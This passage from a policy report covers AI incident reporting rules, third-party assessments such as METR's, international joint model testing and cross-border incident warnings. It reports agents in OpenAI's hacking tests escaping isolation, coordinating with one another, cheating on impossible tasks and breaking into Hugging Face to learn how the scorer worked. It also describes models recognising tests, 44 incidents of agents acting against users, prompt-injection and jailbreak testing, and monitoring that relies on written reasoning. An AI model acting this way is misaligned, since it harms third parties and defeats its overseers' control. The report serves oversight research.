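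| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A quarterly summary | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | "Without undue delay" in the act, and 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | No regular report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

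SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a report with each new model and a safety framework that covers both internal use and public release. Developers send incident reports and summaries about internal use confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it fell under that exception. This is a serious gap for forecasters, because near misses are much more common than catastrophes and so give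 a better idea of the underlying rate.

The penalties are small, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million line. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework, and a vague framework is easier to comply with. Two other provisions of SB 53 may do more to keep reports honest. One forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The other protects employees who report dangers, which gives officials a second source if a company's summary leaves something out.

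New York's shorter deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, so a company that takes a month to determine this can still report on time. An exchange that relies on such reports should ask for both the date of the incident and the date the developer recognised it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice. The code requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain, and a report on each model. It allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach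 such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Most of the large American developers signed the code, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

The AI Act's requirement to keep technical documentation may be its most valuable part for forecasters. The documentation must include the amount of computing used for training, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Costa's audit found no public compute figure for most closed systems. Outside researchers have tried to guess these figures, but the Commission may already have the right to obtain them for systems on the European market.

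The act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it mostly doesn't cover models that only the company's own researchers use. European officials can therefore learn a good deal about a product but little about the stronger model that helped to build it. Californian officials receive a summary of the risks from that stronger model, though they have no comparable right to its training figures. Combining the two sets of documents would give a much better picture than either does alone.

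### Whether regulators may pass it on

California's Office of Emergency Services may send the reports it receives to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The list does not include foreign governments, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report that combines incidents and removes the companies' names. Foreign governments will be able to read that report, but they may learn of an incident months after it happened. The report also won't show whether ten incidents happened at one company or at ten.

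The AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. Kenya or Brazil would have to negotiate such an agreement first, and officials in Brussels would still decide which exchanges were necessary.

A simpler way around these limits is to ask the developer for a copy of the report it has already written. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act stops a company from sending its own report abroad, though export rules might restrict technical details. A country with a large enough market could make providing the copy a condition of doing business there, and smaller countries could ask jointly.

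### What Chinese developers disclose

None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated came from a Chinese company. But 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry association in December 2024.

Chinese developers' main legal duty is to their own government. Before a company offers the Chinese public a service that generates text or images, it must assess the service's security and file the result with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not the files. Even the full files would be of limited use for forecasting cyberattacks, because many of the questions concern content that the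 state forbids.

Chinese developers reveal more by publishing their models, which outsiders can test. But outsiders lack information about unreleased models, internal use and failures, and they often lack the developer's own safety test results.

The EU's AI Act applies to both American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. It exempts many open-weight models from its documentation requirements, but not those that pose systemic risk. The AI Office is therefore one of the few bodies that could require developers of the strongest American and Chinese models to provide the same documents.

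### METR's pilot with four companies

Regulators mostly read what a company sends them, but an assessor can test the model itself. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, tried this with several companies at once in early 2026 to assess the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the raw reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote a public report on the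 industry. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but no company had the right to approve or block the report.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but couldn't have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. This conclusion depended on facts that only the developers had. One of them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that the design of each company's best model prevented it from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitors that read the written reasoning can work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts that the public report also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some of these incidents came from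 the companies' private records.

Forecasters can't turn the 44 incidents into a failure rate because METR gathered them from published documents, private reports and its own tests, which have no common count of agent-days to divide by. The incidents show that such failures happen at several companies, but a company that logged its agents more carefully would also have had more incidents to report.

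METR says that, in return for cooperating, the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It mentioned an omission only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, and several illustrative details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could neither firmly defend nor tie closely to the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't learn which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring.

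Until a company approved the first disclosure of its own non-public information, it could also leave the pilot without METR revealing that it had taken part. This made it easier for companies to agree to an untested procedure. It also creates the same bias as letting companies look at their own failure records before deciding whether to join a shared pool. If a fifth company had joined, seen a damning private report and left, the published findings would have looked better than the truth, and nobody outside could have corrected for it. A fairer rule for later rounds would be to announce the participants at the start, let them leave at any time, and make any departure public.

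The pilot was fairly quick. METR assessed the situation up to 16 March and published its findings on 19 May. At the recent pace of progress, the length of task that leading models could complete would have grown by roughly 23% to 44% between those dates, so forecasters using the findings would have a modest error to correct.

METR assessed whole companies at a fixed date, whereas most earlier studies assessed one model at its release. A model can cause trouble inside a company for months before customers see it, and some models never go on sale. Regular dates also give forecasters a series of assessments that doesn't depend on when a company launches a product. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. By early December it had published two further studies, both about Anthropic alone.

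### More access and more redaction

The larger of those was the study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Zvi, the company let METR see scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing budgets, staff surveys, spending on agents and the number of code changes, and let it interview about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages.

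According to the redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore knows that there is a stronger argument than the one it can read, and roughly what that argument is about.

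Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risk that METR worries about. McCandlish also concedes that the information is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible for training methods, but weaker for something like the wording of a staff survey, which would help a competitor very little.

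*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why an assessor's verdict isn't enough. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Financial auditors apply rules that other accountants know, but AI assessors have to use judgement. If the evidence stays hidden, other researchers can't find mistakes in that judgement or develop the missing rules.

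Outside reviewers can catch problems that a government would miss if it read only the developer's own risk report. In a section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its current models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this section and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and that the evidence in the report did not adequately support the conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

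The August report is also useful because Anthropic voluntarily included a score for an unreleased model, which forecasters rarely get. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the model "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for the preview of Mythos and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The report described the situation on 15 July, about a month before publication.

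In October, Anthropic began to put Amodei's plan for independent evaluators into practice with a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

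Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, started at that level. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture could matter a good deal, because the pilot's conclusion about monitoring relied partly on how the models work. If a future design let a model reason at length without writing anything down, METR might have to rely on what the company says about it.

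CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and that experts worry about independence because the companies choose who reviews them. METR's account of the pilot supports that worry, since METR admits there that the need for good relationships with companies influenced its decisions. If a regulator could appoint the assessor, or at least pick one from a list, the assessor would depend less on the companies. It would probably get less informal help from their staff, so it would also need a legal right to records.

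None of these arrangements includes a foreign government. A modest improvement would be to let a second body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, read METR's full report under the same duty of secrecy and state publicly whether it agrees. Anthropic would not have to reveal anything new to competitors, and readers abroad would no longer depend on one American organisation's judgement. Given the export order of June 2026, Anthropic would be wise to get a licence before sharing the report.

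### Exchange among companies

Companies sometimes tell each other things they wouldn't tell the public. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws that let people get round safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse models, and capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm. Members' safety frameworks give some idea of what this involves. Amazon's mentions patterns of attack and the responses to them, and Anthropic's mentions worrying capabilities related to weapons.

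The Forum's six members at the end of 2024 were also the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues. Membership may encourage good practice, but the companies that join probably already took the subject seriously. The Forum publishes technical reports but keeps warnings among its members, so outsiders can't count the warnings or judge how quickly members share them. *AI Security Priorities* finds gaps in who takes part, in the depth of the security work and in routine operational sharing.

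As a remedy, it suggests an information sharing and analysis centre, of the kind that banks, energy companies and hospitals already use. Suppose a developer discovers a sentence that makes AI agents reveal passwords when it is hidden in a web page. The developer reports this to the centre. Analysts remove the developer's name, check whether other members have seen the same trick, and mark the warning to show who may read it. They send it out in a format that members' security software can process automatically. Other developers can block the sentence the same day, and they report back if they find it in their own records.

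*AI Security Priorities* ranks information and incident sharing second for importance, behind only a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. It ranks sixth for cost-effectiveness, which accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing. More than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society contributed to the ranking, but only 14 people scored the priorities at the workshop and seven others judged their difficulty, so the exact positions mean little. The ranking is evidence that people who work in security want a centre for sharing this information, but it doesn't measure how much harm the centre would prevent. The White House had already called for one in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and a year later the experts still listed it as a project for someone to take up.

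A centre of this kind would serve defenders better than forecasters. Its members want to know what to block today, and they don't need to know how many agents ran without trouble to do that. To be useful to forecasters as well, the centre would have to collect that number from each member and publish totals.

Borders are less of an obstacle here than in the other routes. The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, has members in more than 70 countries. But membership rules can exclude organisations as effectively as borders can. *AI Security Priorities* suggests fees, and reporting requirements linked to the benefits of membership, so that nobody benefits without contributing. A health ministry in a poor country may badly need the warnings but has little money and few incidents to report. A centre with foreign members would have to exempt such bodies or find sponsors for them. Chinese developers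 are unlikely to join in any case, because the same document lists distillation and intrusion by foreign states among the threats members should share information about.

### A minimum disclosure for forecasters

Companies and regulators already hold most of the information a forecaster needs, but in different formats and under different rules. A short standard form would help more than another general promise of openness. The last column of the table shows who can get each item at the end of 2026.

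| Field | What the developer would state | Who can get it now |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | A code name, when training ended, and when staff or customers began using it | Assessors, and the public after release |
| Training compute | A range no wider than a factor of two | The EU's AI Office, for models on the European market |
| Test results | The score, the version of the test, the number of attempts, the computing allowed per answer, and whether safeguards were on | Assessors, and the AI Office in part |
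| Internal use | Agent-days by type of work, and what the agents had permission to do | Nobody outside on a regular basis |
| Incidents and near misses | The number at each level of severity, including zero, with the date of each event and the date of its discovery | Regulators, for the most serious ones |
| Safeguards | When outsiders last tried to get round them, how long it took, and whether the developer has fixed the problem | Hired testers |
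| Effect of AI on research | The estimated speed-up, and how the developer measured it | METR, at Anthropic |
| Earlier prediction | What the developer expected of this model before training it | Nobody |
| Omissions | What kind of information is missing, and whether an assessor thinks it would change the conclusions | Readers of some METR reports |

Some of this information needs to be more detailed in particular cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of a serious incident to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and whether the agent tried to deceive anyone. For tests related to chemical and biological weapons, developers could begin with STREAM, a standard for reporting enough about a test that others can judge how rigorous it was. METR staff helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

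Developers should fill in the form every three months, whether or not they have released anything. California's summaries already follow roughly that schedule. If each form came out a month after the quarter ended, the newest available figures would be one to four months old. At the recent pace, the time horizon would double at most once in that time. Fixed dates would also stop a company from waiting for a good quarter to report.

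The public version could leave out the code names and give incident counts as ranges, while an assessor or regulator received the exact figures and confirmed that the two versions matched. Companies would probably resist the internal-use field most. It would also be new work for some of them, which may never have counted how many days their agents run.

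## Making test results comparable between countries

Even if every developer reported its test results on the same form, forecasters would need to know how each team had run the test to compare the scores safely. In October and November 2024, government testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same tests to Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American team measured 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

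Both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they exchanged code and saved answers, they traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the software that extracted the final number from each answer. If the limit is too low, the model is cut off before it reaches an answer, and the software records a failure. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The error rate in Singapore's first result had been 2.7 times the corrected rate.

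A larger gap appeared on another test, SQuAD2.0, although nobody had made a mistake. The test measures reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer. The American team's score was 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason first and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The American score better reflects what a skilled user can get from the model, and the British score what a casual user will get. If a forecaster compared one country's model tested the American way with another's tested the British way, a 9-point difference might come entirely from the testing method.

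### Why results differ

Two teams may be testing slightly different models under the same name. Companies that host a model for others sometimes compress it to save money, or limit how much text it can take in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, warns that a model's abilities can differ materially depending on who hosts it. A model's answers also vary from run to run, even when testers set the randomness (the "temperature") to zero.

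The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each hacking task in a test. It scores 20% on average with one attempt per task, but about 89% if it gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success. The 89% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20% figure to a defender who needs the model to work the first time. For agents, testers also have to choose which tools the agent can use and how many tokens (pieces of text) it can produce before they stop it.

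Language and scoring also make results more difficult to compare. A literal translation can make a task harder or make it sound odd. When a question has no single right answer, testers often use another language model to grade the responses, and it may make mistakes in the same languages where the tested model is weakest.

### The International Network

The 2024 trial was the first joint test of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. These members founded the Network in November 2024 to build common methods for testing advanced AI. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to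 share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops "safety", which fits the Network's focus on measuring AI rather than judging whether a given model is safe enough to release.

China, India and Brazil are not members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and Kenya is the only African member. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Given that aim, China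 seems unlikely to join soon.

### Three joint tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* (July 2025) describes the Network's third joint test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later one up to October 2026 and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

| Date | Models | Subjects | Languages | Members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
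| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | 14 in the general knowledge test | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests, and hacking (Mistral Large only) | 10 for harmful requests | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models as general agents, two as hackers | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | 9 for fraud and leaks | Singapore, Britain, Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

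In the general knowledge part of the first test, the American team found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But all the worked examples the team gave it were in English, which may have caused part of the gap.

The second test therefore used native speakers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and members then checked the automatic judge's marks by hand. Safeguards were slightly weaker in the other languages, but within about 10–15% of English.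 They worked worst against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

Adan and colleagues reported that the automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, compared with 15.0% in Telugu, for which models have relatively little training data. Testers therefore can't assume that an automatic judge works well in a widely used language. Vij and colleagues observed that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in Japanese, which may have made refusals harder to recognise.

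For the hacking part, Britain tested Mistral Large ten times on each of Cybench's 40 tasks in English and Korean, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French test. The members had learned from the first trial to agree on the prompts in advance. They also all used Inspect, Britain's open-source software. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this made the results quicker to review.

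### Testing agents together

All the members except the United States took part in the third test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks, in which agents could use simulated tools such as email or a payment service. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to send private information to someone who shared a name with another contact. The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

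A larger closed model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. A smaller open-weight model averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The larger model was safer in English (57%) than in Farsi (47%), but the smaller one did better in French (35%) than in English (24%). These comparisons are rough because the test had 156 tasks and was run once. A pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the 10-point gap between English and Farsi could be partly due to chance.

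Two automatic judges did worse than the judge in the second test. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The effect on the final score depends on the direction of the errors. If people pass 46 out of 100 runs and the judge disagrees with them on 24, the judge's pass rate is also 46% when half the errors are too lenient and half too strict. It is 70% when they are all too lenient. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were too strict, so a country that relied on them alone could see a difference between languages that came entirely from the scoring.

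Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part with two open-weight models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F. Each model made ten attempts at every task in Cybench and in InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. In one comparison, Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode and 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Someone told that a model solved 10% of hacking tasks therefore couldn't judge how good it was without knowing which tasks were used.

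The members then varied one setting at a time:

- Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.
- Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average InterCode score by 39%, but had little effect on Model F. (The summary at the end of the hacking part swaps the two models, contradicting the detailed results.)
- Removing a programming tool lowered scores only modestly, because the agents found other ways to run code. They used far more tokens to do it.
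- Repeating the tasks reduced the uncertainty up to about five attempts, and further attempts added little. On about half of the InterCode tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

Faults in the test also lowered the scores. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Some of the difference between the two models' scores may therefore reflect how well they handled a faulty test environment.

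These results are 17 months old. If the length of tasks that models can complete has kept doubling every four to seven months, today's leading models can complete tasks 5 to 19 times as long. The members' finding that a larger token budget makes no difference is especially likely to be out of date, since a stronger model may use the extra tokens well. Seah and colleagues recommend testing several token limits on a comparable model before choosing one.

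Adan and colleagues also studied who did which job. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, translated material into Kiswahili and analysed results, but Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three tests. They may have preferred other work, and the reports may not list everything they did. Still, nothing in the public record shows that Kenya could repeat the test on a new model without Singapore. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each member direct access to the models and computing power, and checking automatic judges separately in each language. Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu had the highest rates of disagreement in the third test, and no Indian institute took part to catch errors in Hindi or Telugu.

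### What the members agreed

In February 2026 the Network published the points on which its members agreed about automated evaluations. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight:

1. Say what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
2. Explain the methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
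4. Check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
5. Report each evaluation separately, including what the testers did to bring out the model's abilities.
6. Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. Give the uncertainty of the results, and make test conditions resemble real use.
8. Consider different languages and cultures.

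They left five questions open: whether tests should start from a specific account of how harm could happen, what to do first when money is short, which details to keep secret, how far to standardise reports, and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

The British and American teams could have followed all eight points and still got different scores on SQuAD2.0, but their readers would have known why, which is most of what a forecaster needs. The July 2026 guide is more specific. It covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and excludes the tests that matter most for predicting misuse: tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next. To handle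 secrecy, Canada's institute has suggested publishing an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding dangerous test items and ways around safeguards.

### How to run a joint test

Suppose institutes in several countries want to know how well a new open-weight model finds software flaws. Combining the guide with the lessons of the three joint tests gives the following procedure:

1. The institutes write down the question, the decision that depends on it and an outline of the report before anyone runs the model.
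2. They choose a test that is still hard enough to rank the best models, preferably one with unpublished answers, and read some of its tasks.
3. They agree on the exact version of the model, who hosts it, the temperature, the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts.
4. Native speakers check the translations, including the tools. In the third test, some tools failed because translators had changed a name in the task but not in the tool.
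5. Each team refines its prompts on one part of the tasks and keeps the rest, typically 20–30%, for the final result. Otherwise it may end up with prompts that suit only those particular questions.
6. Each team does a small trial run, reads the transcripts and compares its scores with published ones. It then runs the full test with the agreed settings, and tries its own variations afterwards.
7. Human reviewers score a sample in each language without seeing the automatic judge's marks.
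8. The teams publish every score with its margin of error, the settings, the software version and any disagreement they couldn't resolve.

Disagreement usually appears in the sixth and seventh steps. To find the cause, each team can score the other's saved transcripts. If their scores match, the difference arose while the model was working, so they should compare prompts, hosting and limits. If the scores differ, the problem is in the scoring. Teams should correct errors such as Singapore's answer limit. But when they have made different reasonable choices, they should publish both results, because the average of a skilled user's score and a casual user's score doesn't describe the result for either user.

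### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best models (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, and did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). An earlier study found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). NIST reports that CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

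The eight-month figure is close to what a forecaster needs to predict when a downloadable model will find serious software flaws. But it averages many abilities, and the delay in hacking could be shorter or longer. It also depends on tests and settings chosen by CAISI, a US government body whose job includes representing American interests abroad. The result may still be right, and because DeepSeek published the weights, an institute in China or a neutral country could repeat the measurement.

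Comparing an American score with a Chinese score for the same model would prove little. Three friendly governments differed by 9 points on one reading test, so a gap of that size between American and Chinese scores wouldn't show that either side had cheated. CAISI and a Chinese institute would learn more by running one open-weight model on the same tasks with the same settings, then scoring each other's transcripts. Neither would have to reveal anything about an unreleased model. Extending this to closed American models would be harder, because Chinese testers would need access that the US government might forbid.

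Some Chinese experts want comparable tests too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by people from Beijing and Cambridge, calls for countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, whose models such tests would cover, though these staff don't speak for the Chinese government.

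### When a model recognises a test

Some agents in the third joint test seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation, which may have changed how they behaved. One made up an identity for a social security application and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Reviewers noticed at least two such cases in English with the larger model and five with the smaller one. There may have been more, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The Network's guide tells evaluators to report any signs they see, but says that measuring awareness a model doesn't express is still a research problem.

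Joint testing can help teams spot details that might show a model it is being tested. For example, the simulated version of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't accept the site's usual search commands. A member who knows a local payment service or government form could spot similar mistakes in other simulated tools. Teams can also present the same task to a model in several different ways and see whether its behaviour changes.

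If every institute uses the same software and tasks to make results comparable, a model that recognises one test will probably recognise them all. The institutes' close agreement will then look like confirmation, even if the model behaves differently in real use. Institutes could run a common set of tasks for comparison and a second set that each designs privately, but they still couldn't rule out that a model had recognised the tests and concealed it. Records of real use are a better check, but developers hold them.

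### From test scores to real harm

Even an accurate test of a model's ability can be a poor guide to how much harm will follow, because harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, what else they need and how well their targets defend themselves. The results of the third test are also hard to forecast from. When a harmless task contained a hidden malicious instruction, both models, especially the smaller one, behaved more safely in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspected that the models were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved, which is the opposite of what a forecaster would predict from the scores alone.

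Countries that test agents together can adapt the tasks to resemble local crime. Kenya's fraud tasks mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service common there, and the Hindi version used an Indian equivalent. Testers can also report separately whether an agent refused a harmful task, tried and failed, or completed it. That would show how much of the agent's apparent safety would disappear if it became more capable.

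More testing of this kind can't show how many real frauds to expect from a model with a given score. To learn that, researchers would have to record scores for many models and compare them with the incidents each model later caused, adjusted for how much people used it. None of the three joint tests did this. The scores would be easier to get than the incident counts, because the institutes can produce scores on their own. Developers, companies and police in many countries would have to supply the counts, with the model version and date of each incident.

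## Warning other countries of incidents and near misses

Forecasters can make use of an incident months after it happens, but a country whose computers an AI agent has just entered needs to know within hours. A warning passes through seven steps:

1. Someone notices that an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so.
2. The developer or the victim tells its own government.
3. Officials judge how serious the event is and whether it passes the notification threshold, the agreed level of severity at which one country must tell another.
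4. They notify the other country.
5. The other country checks whether the warning is true.
6. Companies and governments respond, for instance by blocking an attack.
7. Investigators publish what forecasters need, such as dates, model versions and how often such events occur.

If any of the first four steps fails, the other country gets no warning. If each of the four worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of warnings would arrive.

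### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released.

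OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

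OpenAI's first public account was partly wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the test solutions. A week later, it clarified that the unreleased model was a research prototype. Early warnings will often contain mistakes like these, but other companies could still learn from this one which developer's agents to look for in their own records.

METR's investigation was also limited. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI handled its own alarms. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says any important redactions are noted in the text. The most important dates for studying warnings therefore come from the two companies, mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

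| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of a piece of internal software, and take it offline |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents reach the internet again |
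| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement, but doesn't know whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert goes off at OpenAI |
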